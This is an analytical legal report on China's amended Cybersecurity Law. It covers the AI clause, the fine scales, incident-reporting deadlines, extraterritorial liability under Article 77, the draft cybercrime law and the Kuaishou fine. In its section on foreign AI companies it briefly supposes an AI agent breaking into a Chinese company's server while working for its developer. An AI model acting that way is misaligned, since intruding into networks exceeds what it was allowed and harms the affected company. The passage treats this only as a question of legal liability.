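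Haynes Boone's *Strictest Amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law In Effect* (2026) goes much further, saying that the amendment requires operators, "including foreign operators", to consider and deploy risk controls across the whole life cycle of AI development. But Article 20, which the alert quotes in full, does not mention operators, foreign companies or a life cycle, and the alert cites no other article as the source of the requirement. It also says the clause reflects a philosophy of "promoting development through regulation", which is a fair description of Chinese policy but too general to create a duty. The alert mislabels the Generative AI Measures of 2023 as an "Administrative Regulation", when they are a departmental rule, which ranks one level lower.

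A more defensible version of Haynes Boone's view is that a company that builds risk controls now will be better prepared, because the state can hardly strengthen its supervision of AI without demanding something of the companies that make it. That is sensible advice, particularly since other rules already bind AI services, but a company that ignored it would not be in breach of Article 20. IP Helpdesk (2025), an EU advice service for businesses, makes a milder claim of the same kind when it describes the new article as one to "regulate and promote" AI. The text does provide for promotion, but regulation is so far only promised.

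Zou Xuegeng, an associate professor at China University of Political Science and Law, offers an alternative in an article published on 26 September 2026 in Guangming Daily. *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law* (Cowhig, 2026) describes Guangming Daily as the Communist Party's main newspaper for intellectuals. The website of the Party journal Qiushi reprinted the article. That suggests the authorities find the argument acceptable, though a professor's newspaper article does not bind a court or a regulator.

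Zou notes that two departmental rules had already adopted the principle of giving equal weight to development and security. These were the Generative AI Measures and an earlier rule on "deep synthesis", the Chinese regulatory term for AI-generated or AI-altered media. According to Zou, the amendment confirmed in statute the governance experience scattered across such rules. Zou sees the higher fines as part of the same balance.

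Zou has a good case if "governance experience" means the principle, but the text does not support the claim if it means the rules themselves. Article 20 puts support for research next to supervision of risks, a principle that once appeared only in ministry rules and is now in a statute. Companies that offer AI services in China have to file their algorithms with the regulator, undergo security assessments and label generated content, and Article 20 mentions none of these duties. Zou does not claim otherwise. To explain who has which duties, Zou relies on the Supreme People's Court's guidance and on the Labelling Measures, the departmental rule on marking AI-generated content.

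A July interview in Legal Daily, *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), indicates that the amendment did not raise existing AI rules to a higher legal rank. In it, Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, calls the AI clause a "solid legal basis" for trustworthy and controllable AI. But Zhi also proposes that over the next three to five years lawmakers raise algorithm filing, transparency requirements and security assessments above their current rank of departmental rules.

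### What a declaration can still do

A declaratory article is most useful to rule-makers, because a ministry's rule needs a basis in a higher-ranking text. Chinese lawyers call that text the 上位法, or "upper law". Xie places the AI clause, together with the two data statutes of 2021, in the upper-law framework for AI governance, and Fang describes the Cybersecurity Law as a whole as an important upper-law basis. A ministry drafting an AI rule can now cite a statute that mentions AI by name. Before the amendment, it had to rely on general provisions about networks and data.

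The Data Security Law shows that a sentence about the state can help support a heavy duty on companies. Its Article 24 directs the state to establish a security review for data activities that may affect national security, but does not specify which companies must apply. A few months later, the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies cited that law, among others, when they revised their rules on cybersecurity review. Since February 2022, those rules have required an online platform with personal information on more than one million users to apply for a review before it lists its shares abroad.

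Article 20 is somewhat weaker than the comparison suggests. The Data Security Law created a specific power, the review, and made its decisions final, while "strengthening supervision" creates no procedure. Article 20 also doesn't require anyone to write rules, as Chinese statutes often do when the legislature wants them. Article 33 of the Cybersecurity Law, for example, requires the State Council to define critical information infrastructure and set measures to protect it. An amendment to the Environmental Protection Tax Law, passed on the same day as the AI clause, sets stricter requirements. As Changhao describes, the State Council must run a trial tax on additional air pollutants, file the measures with the Standing Committee, and report back within five years with proposals for amending the law. A ministry that relied on Article 20 alone to impose a burdensome new duty on AI developers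 would have a weaker argument than one with an instruction like that.

The clause may also affect which regulator writes the rules. Article 20 does not name a regulator for AI, but the Cyberspace Administration coordinates work under this law. Including the clause here therefore probably strengthens that agency's claim to lead on AI supervision if a science or industry ministry also seeks the role.

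Courts and officials can use a declared principle when a more specific rule leaves them a choice. The Supreme People's Court's September guidance makes equal weight for development and security a guiding idea for AI cases, which Zou presents as an extension of the thinking behind Article 20. A regulator can cite Article 20's phrase on supervision to justify a stricter inspection, and a company can cite its phrase on promoting AI's application to argue for leniency.

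The Cybersecurity Law has been a starting point for fuller legislation before. Fang points out that it was the earliest legal basis for protecting personal information, which got its own statute in 2021. But the 2016 articles on personal information already bound network operators and carried fines, so regulators could enforce them before that statute existed. Article 20 gives regulators nothing to enforce, and a ministry rule based on it alone can carry only the small fines that ministries may set themselves.

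## How the new fines work

Under the amended law, the size of a fine depends mainly on how much harm the violation caused. A company that leaves a server unprotected may receive only a warning if nobody breaks in, but it can be fined RMB 2 million if the same neglect leads to a large data leak. Article 61 sets this scale for network security failures, and several other articles refer back to it. The sums below come from CSET's translation of the full law.

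### The scale for security failures

| What happened | Ordinary network operator | Critical infrastructure operator | Each responsible manager or employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authority finds a breach | RMB 10,000 to 50,000 (optional) | RMB 50,000 to 100,000 (optional) | No fine |
| The operator refuses to correct it, or it harms network security | RMB 50,000 to 500,000 | RMB 100,000 to 1 million | RMB 10,000 to 100,000 |
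| Serious consequences, such as a large data leak or critical infrastructure losing some functions | RMB 500,000 to 2 million | RMB 500,000 to 2 million | RMB 50,000 to 200,000 |
| Especially serious consequences, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions | RMB 2 million to 10 million | RMB 2 million to 10 million | RMB 200,000 to 1 million |

For ordinary operators, the scale applies only to breaches of Articles 23 and 27. Article 23 contains the basic security duties, such as keeping logs and guarding against intrusions. Article 27 requires operators to have an emergency plan, handle vulnerabilities promptly and report incidents. The Chinese text of Article 61 lists only these two articles, as quoted in 新华网's *网警依法查处2起不履行安全保护义务案* (2026), a report of two police cases on the website of the state news agency Xinhua. The summary table by Latham & Watkins instead gives the range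 as Articles 23 to 27 and includes identity checks and security certification, but the articles in between have their own penalties. For example, an operator that fails to check its users' identities faces a maximum of RMB 500,000 under Article 64, however much harm follows.

The column for critical infrastructure operators covers their additional duties, such as background checks, disaster backups and the yearly security assessment. A power company is also a network operator, so as the law is worded, it faces the lower fines for ordinary operators if it fails to keep its logs. Once the consequences are serious, the same fines apply to both kinds of operator.

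Article 61 does not define "refuses to correct" or specify how many records make a leak "large". The Beijing Public Security Bureau's old guidelines give some idea of how police read the first phrase. They counted an operator as refusing if it ignored a correction order, or failed to meet the order's requirements and then broke the law again. They put all leaks caused by such a refusal in one category, whereas the new text sets a separate, higher range of fines for large leaks.

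Article 61 provides only for fines, even at the top of the scale, whereas the Data Security Law also lets the authorities suspend a company's business or revoke its licence after a large leak. The 2022 draft would have let only provincial or national authorities impose the heaviest fines, but Article 61 does not include this restriction.

### Fines for a first breach

The authorities can now fine an operator as soon as they find a breach, whereas the old law began with a warning. Hogan Lovells' *Key updates on the amended cybersecurity law of China* compares the old and new penalties and shows the same change for critical infrastructure operators and for failures to remove banned content.

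The fine for a first breach is optional, because Article 61 uses 可以 ("may") for that fine but not for the heavier ones. JETRO's *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), a guide that Japan's trade promotion agency commissioned from a Beijing law firm, overstates the rule in advising companies that every violation now brings a fine. In one of the two cases on 新华网, police in Ningde found that a company had incomplete security rules and risked letting unauthorised people reach its core equipment. They cited Articles 23 and 61, issued a warning and set a deadline for corrections, but did not fine the company.

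Some articles still require the authorities to give the operator a chance to correct the problem before fining it. Under Article 62, a software provider that leaves a known flaw unrepaired receives an order and a warning, and the authorities can fine it only if it refuses to act or if harm follows. The identity-check article works much the same way.

The amendment also exposes more employees to personal fines. For neglect of basic security duties, the old law fined only the manager directly responsible. Article 61 adds "other directly responsible personnel", which could include an engineer who left a database open. The researcher Zhi Zhenfeng told state television that responsibility used to stop at the company and the post but now reaches the person (环球网, 2026). This is accurate for staff below the manager but overstates the change for managers, whom the old law already fined. Article 61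 imposes no personal fine for a first breach that the company corrects and that does no harm.

### Banned content

Article 69 sets a separate scale of fines for operators that fail to remove, record or report banned content, or that disobey a regulator's order to remove it. Hogan Lovells points out that failure to report is a new ground for punishment.

For a first violation, the regulator orders a correction, issues a warning and a public notice of criticism, and may add a fine of RMB 50,000 to 500,000. If the operator refuses to comply or the circumstances are serious, the fine is RMB 500,000 to 2 million, and the regulator may suspend the business, close the website or app, or revoke a licence. If the impact or consequences are "exceptionally severe", the fine is RMB 2 million to 10 million. The personal fines in the two higher ranges match those in the bottom two rows of the table above.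 App stores and messaging services face the same penalties if they know users are spreading malicious programs or banned material and fail to act.

The translations differ on whether suspension or closure is optional in the worst cases. Geopolitechs translates the clause with "may", while CSET omits it. CSET's version fits the legislative history better, because the Constitution and Law Committee recommended deleting "may" from a clause with this wording. On that reading, a regulator that imposes a top-range fine must also impose at least one of the listed sanctions. Suspending even one service could cost a large platform far more than RMB 10 million.

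Any network operator can face the top range of fines, because Article 69 does not mention critical infrastructure. The article also gives no example of an exceptionally severe impact. The nearest official figures are in the guidelines for grading cybersecurity incidents, which JETRO reproduces. When attackers plant illegal material on an important website, the guidelines treat 100,000 reposts or a million views as the widest spread. These figures do not bind regulators applying Article 69, but if regulators used them, a single popular post on a national platform could count as having an exceptionally severe impact.

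Article 49 requires removal once the operator "discovers" the material, so a platform could argue that it never noticed it. That argument fails once a regulator has sent a removal order, because disobeying the order is itself a violation.

### Can an ordinary company be fined RMB 10 million for poor security?

Latham & Watkins and the Library of Congress both put the limit for ordinary operators at RMB 2 million, but only the Library of Congress presents it as the legal maximum. Latham & Watkins expects that, in practice, only operators of critical infrastructure will face the top fines, because Article 61's only example of especially serious consequences is such infrastructure losing its main functions.

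The text does not support a legal maximum of RMB 2 million for ordinary operators. The two highest ranges apply to "the acts described in the preceding two paragraphs", and the first of those paragraphs covers ordinary operators. The loss of critical infrastructure is introduced by "such as", which makes it an example, so other consequences could count too.

An ordinary company could reach the top range in two ways. First, its neglect could disable someone else's infrastructure. Suppose a small maintenance firm leaves a remote-access account unprotected, and attackers use it to shut down a regional power grid. Article 61 requires that the breach led to the loss of function, but not that the company owns the grid. Second, a leak could be so large that the authorities treat it as worse than "large-scale". The incident guidelines, which could again serve as a yardstick, put a leak in the highest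 of four grades when it exposes the personal information of more than 100 million people, according to Latham & Watkins' *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* (2025).

Few companies hold data on 100 million people or have access to a power grid's controls, so RMB 2 million is a sensible working assumption for the maximum fine on an ordinary retailer or manufacturer, as Latham suggests. It is not a safe assumption for a cloud provider whose customers include hospitals and banks.

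Oddly, an ordinary company that loses millions of customer records will probably be fined at most RMB 2 million under Article 61, while a platform that leaves up a widely shared banned post can be fined RMB 10 million under Article 69. The Personal Information Protection Law closes much of this gap when the lost records contain personal information.

### Fines above RMB 10 million

RMB 10 million is the highest fixed sum in the law, but two articles set fines as multiples and can go far beyond it.

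| Violation | Old maximum for a company | New maximum for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary operator neglects security (Article 61) | RMB 100,000 | RMB 10 million on the wording; probably RMB 2 million in practice |
| Critical infrastructure operator neglects security (Article 61) | RMB 1 million | RMB 10 million |
| Provider installs malicious programs or leaves flaws unrepaired (Article 62) | RMB 500,000 | RMB 10 million |
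| Seller offers uncertified security equipment (Article 63) | No fine | Five times illegal gains |
| Operator fails to check users' identities (Article 64) | RMB 500,000 | RMB 500,000 |
| Company breaks the rules on security testing or publishing vulnerabilities (Article 65) | RMB 100,000 | RMB 10 million |
| Critical infrastructure operator uses products without a required review (Article 67) | Ten times the purchase price | Ten times the purchase price |
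| Operator leaves banned content up (Article 69) | RMB 500,000 | RMB 10 million |

Article 63 covers sellers of key network equipment and specialised security products that have not passed certification or testing. If the seller's illegal gains are below RMB 100,000, the fine is RMB 20,000 to 100,000. Above that, the authorities confiscate the gains and impose a fine of one to five times their value. A company that made RMB 6 million from uncertified firewalls would lose the RMB 6 million and pay a fine of RMB 6 million to 30 million. At five times the gains, the fine passes RMB 10 million once the gains exceed RMB 2 million.

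Under Article 67, a critical infrastructure operator is fined one to ten times the purchase price if it uses products that needed a national security review and did not pass one. A bank that installed an RMB 40 million storage system without the review would be fined between RMB 40 million and RMB 400 million. It would also have to stop using the system and remove any effect on national security. Its responsible managers would each be fined at most RMB 100,000, compared with up to RMB 1 million under Article 61.

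Experts in a state television report carried by 环球网 said the higher, graded fines would show platforms that breaking the law costs far more than it earns. That is plausible for a small company, or for an equipment seller whose fine grows with its gains, but less convincing for a platform with annual sales of RMB 100 billion, which takes in RMB 10 million in less than an hour.

The amendment did not change the penalties for attackers. Under Article 66, if a hacker's offence falls short of a crime, the police can detain the hacker for up to 15 days and impose a fine of up to RMB 1 million. Article 68 sets similar but lower penalties for people who set up websites for fraud or other illegal activities. Government agencies that neglect their own networks are not fined, but Article 72 provides for a correction order from a higher agency and disciplinary action against the officials responsible.

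### When one failure breaks several laws

Article 71 leaves the penalties for certain violations to "relevant laws and administrative regulations" and sets no amounts itself. These violations include misusing personal information and unlawfully storing or transferring critical infrastructure data abroad. For personal information, the relevant law is mainly the Personal Information Protection Law, which sets a maximum fine of RMB 50 million or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

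A company that protects its customer database poorly breaches Article 23 and faces the fines in Article 61. It also breaches Article 44, on securing personal information, and Article 71 refers that breach to the Personal Information Protection Law. The Data Security Law may apply as well. Under Article 29 of the Administrative Penalty Law, however, the authority may fine the company only once for the same act, using whichever provision sets the highest fine.

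Even for minor lapses, the choice of statute can greatly change the possible fine. For a first breach, the Data Security Law allows a fine of RMB 50,000 to 500,000, compared with RMB 10,000 to 50,000 under Article 61 of the Cybersecurity Law. In the second case on 新华网, police in Xiamen found an access flaw in a warehouse system that a company had put into use without a risk assessment. They applied the Data Security Law, but this company also received only a warning and a deadline.

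Three cases Xinhua reported in October 2026 suggest that police choose the statute according to what was at risk. Staff at a medical institution in Zhangzhou exported more than 1,800 work records to a poorly protected computer connected to the internet, and a company in Longyan left its visitor register unprotected. Police punished both under the Data Security Law, although the visitor register held personal information. In Quanzhou, police used the Cybersecurity Law against a company that had left a test phone system online, where attackers took it over to make calls. Because the takeover harmed network security, the fine should have been at least RMB 50,000 unless there were grounds for leniency, but the police did not publish the amount.

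### Leniency

Article 73 requires authorities to reduce or waive a penalty when the Administrative Penalty Law provides for it. JETRO quotes Article 32 of that law, which requires authorities to reduce the penalty if the offender voluntarily removed or lessened the harm, was threatened or deceived into the violation, confessed to a violation that the authorities did not yet know about, or gave valuable help with an investigation.

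Chinese law allows two kinds of reduced penalty. A "lighter" penalty stays within the statutory range but near the bottom, while a "mitigated" one falls below the minimum. For a large data leak, where the range is RMB 500,000 to 2 million, a lighter fine might be RMB 600,000 and a mitigated one RMB 300,000.

Under Article 33, the authority must not punish a minor violation that the offender promptly corrected and that caused no harm. If a first violation caused slight harm and the offender promptly corrected it, the authority may waive the penalty. The authority also must not punish a company that can prove it was not at fault, unless another statute or State Council regulation provides otherwise. A company that met every security requirement and was attacked through a previously unknown flaw might succeed with that defence.

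Article 73 gives companies no new right, because all of this already applied before 2026 under the Administrative Penalty Law, which covers administrative penalties in general. But a waiver may be more useful to companies now. Under the old law, a company that corrected a harmless first violation received only a warning, so it had little to gain from a waiver. Today a waiver can save it up to RMB 50,000 under Article 61 or RMB 500,000 under Article 69.

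The Cyberspace Administration has also tried to make its offices more consistent. It issued rules on penalty discretion on 26 June 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert, and they took effect that August. MLex's *China sets new administrative penalty benchmarks for Internet regulators* (2025) reports that the rules divide decisions into five levels, from no penalty to an aggravated one, and explain how to calculate a fine at each level. The rules bind the administration's offices, while the police, who handle many ordinary security cases, are a separate authority.

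### Reporting an incident on time

Article 27 requires operators to report security incidents "in accordance with regulations". A departmental rule of the Cyberspace Administration has set the deadlines for these reports since 1 November 2025. China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures* is a full translation of the rule.

| Who reports | Deadline | To whom |
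|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure operator | 1 hour | Its industry's infrastructure regulator and the police |
| Central government body | 2 hours | Its own internet affairs office |
| Any other network operator | 4 hours | The provincial Cyberspace Administration office |

Only incidents in the top three of the four grades must be reported under this rule. For an ordinary company, an incident reaches the third-highest grade if it leaks more than a million people's personal information or causes a direct loss of more than RMB 5 million, according to *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, a guide by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun. An interruption of essential services for more than 100,000 people also counts. The rule's fourth section limits the duty to the top three grades, and Zhong Lun and JETRO both read it that way, although Latham & Watkins warned clients that even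 incidents in the lowest grade were reportable. JETRO expects few Japanese companies in China to have a reportable incident, because they hold limited amounts of data.

The first report must identify the company and the affected system, describe the incident and its effects, and list the measures taken. After a ransomware attack, it must also state the amount demanded. If the company does not yet know the cause or likely course of the incident, it can add those details later. The deadline for adding them is 24 hours according to China Law Library, and 72 hours according to Inside Privacy and JETRO. The 72-hour deadline is better supported, since JETRO also includes it in a reporting form modelled on the regulator's own. A final report is due within 30 days after the company finishes dealing with the incident. The company's contracts with outside security and maintenance firms must also require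 those firms to notify it of incidents.

A late report breaches Article 27, so the fines in Article 61 apply. Inside Privacy mentions the RMB 10 million maximum in discussing late reports, but a late report that does no harm falls in the first row of the scale, where the fine is optional and at most RMB 50,000. Under the rule, punishment is heavier when a late, false or incomplete report leads to serious harm.

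Reporting on time can also help a company, but according to Zhong Lun, the company must also have taken reasonable protective measures, followed its emergency plan and effectively reduced the harm. A company whose carelessness let the attackers in may fail the first of these conditions even if it reports within minutes. It would then have to rely on the general grounds in the Administrative Penalty Law, such as having reduced the harm.

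### An example: a chatbot company with a weak password

Suppose a company runs a chatbot with 30 million users and had sales of RMB 2 billion last year. It is not a critical infrastructure operator. Its database of phone numbers and conversations is connected to the internet, and the administrator's password is "123456". The table shows the fines in three situations.

| What happened | Cybersecurity Law: company | Cybersecurity Law: each responsible person | Personal Information Protection Law: company |
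|---|---|---|---|
| Police find the password before anyone misuses it | Warning; optional fine of RMB 10,000 to 50,000 | No fine | Warning; up to RMB 1 million if the company refuses to correct the problem |
| Thieves copy the data of 200,000 users | RMB 50,000 to 500,000 | RMB 10,000 to 100,000 | As above, or up to RMB 100 million if the authority considers the breach serious |
| Thieves copy the data of 12 million users | RMB 500,000 to 2 million | RMB 50,000 to 200,000 | Up to RMB 100 million, if serious |

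In the first situation, the Cybersecurity Law is stricter because it allows an immediate fine. The Personal Information Protection Law allows a fine for an ordinary breach only after the company has refused to correct it. If the company changes the password the same day, it can ask for a waiver, arguing that the violation was minor and harmless. The police might reply that an open database of 30 million people's conversations is not minor. They could also use the Data Security Law, whose first fine is RMB 50,000 to 500,000.

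The theft of 200,000 users' data causes harm, so the authority must now fine the company under Article 61. The leak is too small to require a report within four hours, unless the company's direct losses exceed RMB 5 million. But the Personal Information Protection Law separately requires the company to notify the authorities. The company must also tell the people affected, unless it has effectively prevented any harm to them. The largest uncertainty is whether the authority will consider the breach serious. If it does, the maximum fine under the Personal Information Protection Law rises from RMB 1 million to 5% of turnover, which is RMB 100 million for this company.

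A leak affecting 12 million users would almost certainly count as large-scale under Article 61. It also falls in the second-highest incident grade, which starts at 10 million people. If the company discovers the theft at 9 a.m., it must report it to the provincial office by 1 p.m., and that office then has an hour to inform the national regulator. The maximum fine under Article 61 is RMB 2 million, which is 0.1% of the company's sales. The maximum under the Personal Information Protection Law is 50 times as high, and the authority would have to use that law if it considered the breach serious.

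If the attackers instead use the password to shut down the chatbot for three days without touching any user data, the company faces a fine of RMB 50,000 to 500,000 under Article 61. The weak password still breaches the Personal Information Protection Law, but the authority can fine the company under that law only if it considers the breach serious or the company refuses to correct the problem.

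## When people and companies outside China can be held liable

Article 77 of the amended law makes people and organisations outside mainland China liable for activities that endanger China's cybersecurity. It replaced Article 75, which covered only harm to critical information infrastructure, and only where the consequences were serious. The new article drops both conditions for liability, but the authorities can still freeze assets or impose other sanctions only where the consequences are serious.

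CSET notes that 境外, the Chinese term translated as "outside", literally means outside the borders of the mainland, so it includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan as well as foreign countries. A data centre company in Hong Kong can therefore be liable under Article 77, just as one in Singapore can.

### The old and new articles compared

| | Article 75 (June 2017 to December 2025) | Article 77 (since January 2026) |
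|---|---|---|
| What the activity must endanger | Critical information infrastructure | China's cybersecurity |
| Examples of the activity | Attacks, intrusions, interference and damage | None |
| When legal liability arises | If the consequences are serious | Whatever the consequences |
| When the authorities may impose sanctions | If the consequences are serious | If the consequences are serious |

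The power to freeze assets dates from the original law. Inquirer's *China's cybersecurity draft law targets foreign hackers* (2016) reported that the draft for the third and final reading included this power as a measure against foreign hackers who threatened the country's infrastructure.

If a hacker in another country breaks into a Chinese furniture maker's network and copies a few design files, Article 77 applies. The earlier Article 75 did not cover such a theft, because a furniture maker is not critical infrastructure. Under Article 77, the authorities could freeze the hacker's assets only if the theft had serious consequences.

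Some advisers do not clearly separate the two steps. Latham & Watkins describes the article as covering overseas activity that endangers China's cybersecurity "and subsequently causes serious consequences", which would exclude the furniture maker's hacker. The law firm CMS is closer to the text in saying that the amendment lowers the threshold for liability.

After the vote, the legislature said that one aim of the amendment was to apply the law more widely abroad, according to *中国サイバーセキュリティ法の改正について* (2025), a paper by CISTEC, a Japanese body that follows security-related trade controls. Geopolitechs's translation of the Constitution and Law Committee's 24 October report does not discuss the change.

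### Liability "in accordance with law"

Article 77 sets no fine or prison term. It only provides for pursuing legal liability "in accordance with law", so any penalty must come from another provision. For hacking, that could be the Criminal Law or, in less serious cases, Article 66 of the Cybersecurity Law. A victim could also claim damages.

The legal scholar Donald Clarke has examined almost identical wording in the Law on the Promotion of Ethnic Unity and Progress, in force since July 2026. He says the clause could be read narrowly, as restating existing liability and leaving the limits in Article 8 of the Criminal Law in place, or broadly, as overriding those limits. Article 8 allows foreigners to be prosecuted for crimes committed abroad against the Chinese state or its citizens only if the crime carries a minimum sentence of at least three years and is punishable where it took place.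 Clarke leans towards the broader reading, because otherwise the clause would have no point.

That argument is weaker for Article 77, which would serve a purpose even on the narrower reading because it also authorises sanctions. The limits in Article 8 may also matter little for hackers. Jeremy Daum, in a comment that Clarke added to the analysis, points out that Article 6 of the Criminal Law treats a crime as committed in China if its effects occur there. A foreigner who broke into a Chinese company's network could therefore probably have been prosecuted even before 2026. For such a person, the main change is that the Ministry of Public Security can now also impose sanctions when the victim is an ordinary company.

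Chinese authorities still need to take someone into custody to prosecute them. Clarke advises people worried about the ethnic unity law to stay out of China, Hong Kong, Macao and any country likely to give in to Chinese pressure. The same advice would apply to anyone facing charges under Article 77.

### Asset freezes and other sanctions

If the consequences are serious, the Ministry of Public Security and other departments may freeze the offender's assets or take "other necessary sanctions". Article 77 does not define serious consequences. The ministry might well use the examples in Article 61, such as a large data leak, but Article 77 does not require it to.

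The article also sets no limit on the value of the assets or the length of a freeze, and it does not require a court order. The RMB 10 million ceiling on fines does not apply to freezes. If a foreign software company had RMB 300 million in Chinese bank accounts, the authorities could in principle freeze all of it, and the company would still own the money but could not use it. A company with no assets within China's reach has little to fear from a freeze, though it might care about the "other" sanctions, which the article does not specify.

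China can also put pressure on foreign companies through their Chinese customers, without using Article 77. The law firm Linklaters gives the example of Micron, an American maker of memory chips that reportedly failed a Chinese cybersecurity review in 2023. Operators of critical infrastructure in China can no longer buy its products, so Micron loses sales even though the legal duty falls on the buyers.

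### What "endanger" could cover beyond hacking

Attacks and intrusions clearly endanger cybersecurity as the law defines it (in Article 78 of the official text, numbered 76 in CSET's translation). Some forms of remote help do too. Article 29 bans supplying tools made specifically for intrusion or data theft, and providing technical support, advertising or payment services to people one knows are endangering cybersecurity. A foreign payment company that knowingly handles money for a gang attacking Chinese networks could therefore be liable even if it never accesses a network in China.

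It is less clear whether Article 77 covers accidents. Suppose a foreign company sends out a faulty software update that shuts down computers in hundreds of Chinese hospitals. The company could be liable because the networks are no longer reliable, the definition of cybersecurity includes preventing accidents, and Article 77 does not mention intent. But "engage in activities that endanger" cybersecurity is an odd way to describe a mistake, and the activities listed in Article 29 are all things people normally do on purpose. A careless company therefore has a reasonable but uncertain defence.

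Article 77 probably does not cover political speech from abroad, at least on the wording. Article 13 bans endangering cybersecurity and separately bans using networks for purposes such as inciting subversion. If banned content counted as a danger to cybersecurity, the second ban would be largely unnecessary. Regulators also have a separate remedy for banned content from abroad, which they can have blocked under Article 52 (Article 50 in DigiChina's translation of the 2016 law).

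Arguments like this one, based on the law's wording, may not protect someone the authorities are determined to punish. Clarke, writing about the ethnic unity law, calls it "utterly unrealistic" to expect Chinese officials to read a clause closely when the state wants to go after someone.

### What this means for a foreign AI company

The law's ordinary duties apply only to networks in mainland China, which Latham & Watkins takes to mean networks that are physically there. Article 77 does not extend those duties to companies abroad. A chatbot company with all its servers and offices in California does not have to keep logs for six months, file a security grading with the Chinese police or report an incident within four hours under this law. If it opens an office in Shanghai, it becomes a network operator for the network there. A Chinese developer that builds an app on the company's model is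 itself a network operator.

Some law firms' advice goes further than Article 77. Latham & Watkins tells entities outside China to review whether their activities could endanger the country's cybersecurity, which is a sensible precaution, but the article does not require it. Article 77 also does not support Haynes Boone's claim that foreign operators must build risk controls into AI development.

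A foreign AI company's liability risk depends on what goes wrong. If a user in China gets a foreign chatbot to write malicious code and attacks a factory with it, the case against the company is weak. A general-purpose chatbot is not a tool made specifically for attacks, and the company probably did not know what the user was doing. The case would be stronger if Chinese police had warned the company about the account and it had done nothing.

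The problem would be more serious if an AI agent broke into a Chinese company's server while working for its developer abroad. Article 77 is meant for activities such as intrusion into a network in China. The developer could argue that it never told the agent to break in, but the article contains no express exception for that.

The Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law fit data leaks abroad better than Article 77 does. Suppose a foreign chatbot company stores Chinese users' conversations in Singapore, and thieves copy them. The confidentiality of data is part of cybersecurity, but the network is outside China, and the company did not carry out the attack. Linklaters notes that the other two laws already let the authorities pursue companies abroad that handle data in ways that harm China's national security, the public interest or people's rights. Article 77 would become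 more relevant if the stolen conversations contained passwords that let the thieves into networks in China.

### The draft cybercrime law

Other Chinese laws and bills also cover conduct abroad. The 2022 law against telecom and online fraud, *中华人民共和国反电信网络诈骗法*, applies to people abroad who defraud victims in the mainland and to those who supply the fraudsters with products or services. A draft law on cyberbullying, published in July 2026, would hold overseas organisations and individuals accountable for abuse aimed at people in China, according to *Internet platforms violating rules may face fines up to 10 million yuan* (Du, 2026).

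The draft Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law (*网络犯罪防治法（征求意见稿）*) is the bill that would matter most to foreign AI companies. The Ministry of Public Security published it on 31 January 2026. It has 68 articles and includes a chapter on cross-border crime.

| Article of the draft | Conduct abroad | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A provider serving users in the mainland breaks the law and harms national security, the public interest or people's lawful rights | Legal liability |
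| 53 | A provider serving users in the mainland supports cybercrime | The Cyberspace Administration may block its service |
| 54 | Someone commits crimes such as fraud, gambling or spreading obscene material, aimed at the mainland | Authorities freeze or seize the proceeds; a court may confiscate them; limits on investment in China |
| 55 | Someone spreads false information that harms China's sovereignty, security, development interests or public interest | Asset freezes, entry restrictions and limits on investment in China |
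| 56 | A foreigner commits offences listed in the draft's third chapter | Ban on entering China |

Article 55 would cover speech that Article 77 appears not to cover. It requires only false information and harm to interests that officials could define very broadly, not a threat to a network or serious consequences. The authorities could freeze the Chinese assets of a foreign newspaper or research institute over a report they called false.

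Article 2 matters more to AI companies because it would make foreign providers liable for breaching the draft's preventive duties. Under Article 42, AI services would have to detect and stop users who commit crimes or mass-produce malicious code, keep records and report them to the police. Article 40 would require generative AI services to detect and block the use of their products to spread rumours or defame people. The maximum fine for neglecting these duties would be RMB 5 million for the company and RMB 200,000 for each responsible person.

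Under this draft, the chatbot company whose user attacked a factory would be much more exposed to penalties. The authorities could punish it for failing to detect or report the malicious code, even if it knew nothing about the attack, provided the failure harmed one of the interests in Article 2. The draft does not make clear whether a company "serves" users in China if it bars them but some get around the block.

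Human Rights Watch called the cybercrime bill's reach abroad "abusive" and its offences vague in *China: Cybercrime Bill Entrenches Censorship, Surveillance* (2026). Nie (2026), in *New PRC Cybercrime Law Heralds Digital Iron Curtain*, describes the bill as a shift from reactive policing to preventing offences. That description fits the AI duties, which apply before anyone has committed a crime.

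Public consultation on the draft cybercrime law closed on 2 March 2026, according to CMS's *China releases draft law on preventing cybercrime for public comment*. The State Council is due to submit the bill to the Standing Committee. In mid-February, NPC Observer's *Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law of the People's Republic of China* listed the bill as planned, with no date for a vote. It had been only a backup item in each of the legislature's annual plans from 2021 to 2025.

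## Fines under the law in its first year

On 6 February 2026, five weeks after the amendment took effect, Beijing's internet regulator fined the video platform Kuaishou RMB 119.1 million under the Cybersecurity Law. The fine was about twelve times the highest fixed fine in the amended law, and it concerned an incident in December 2025, when the old, far lower fines still applied. Most other penalties that the authorities announced in 2026 were warnings, or fines without a published amount.

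### The Kuaishou case

Kuaishou, the closest rival to Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, averaged about 410 million daily users in 2025, according to the technology news site DoNews. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reported that attackers hit Kuaishou's livestreaming service at about 10 p.m. on 22 December 2025, and that many users said they had seen vulgar, violent or explicit material. Obscene videos disrupted several livestreams, and Kuaishou temporarily closed its livestreaming portal in response, according to Caixin Global's *Kuaishou Hit With $17 Million Fine After Livestreaming Breakdown* (2026). According to DoNews' summary of an analysis by the Chinese security firm Huorong, the attack was rapid and automated, used AI to coordinate the attackers' tools, and came at the hour when defences were weakest.

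Kuaishou said it had quickly restored the system and reported the attack to the authorities (Guo, 2026, *Kuaishou Fined US$16.5 Million Over Pornographic Livestreaming*). The Beijing office of the Cyberspace Administration then investigated on the national regulator's instructions (MLex, 2026, *Chinese app Kuaishou fined 119.1 million yuan for cybersecurity, content lapses*). The office announced the penalty 46 days after the attack, whereas the Didi investigation had taken a year.

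According to Marketing-Interactive's *Kuaishou fined RMB$119.1m for failing to curb pornographic content*, the regulator found that Kuaishou had not met its security duties, had been slow to deal with vulnerabilities and other risks, and had not immediately stopped or removed banned content. Besides the fine, the regulator issued a warning, set a deadline for corrections, and told the company to deal with the accounts involved and discipline the people responsible.

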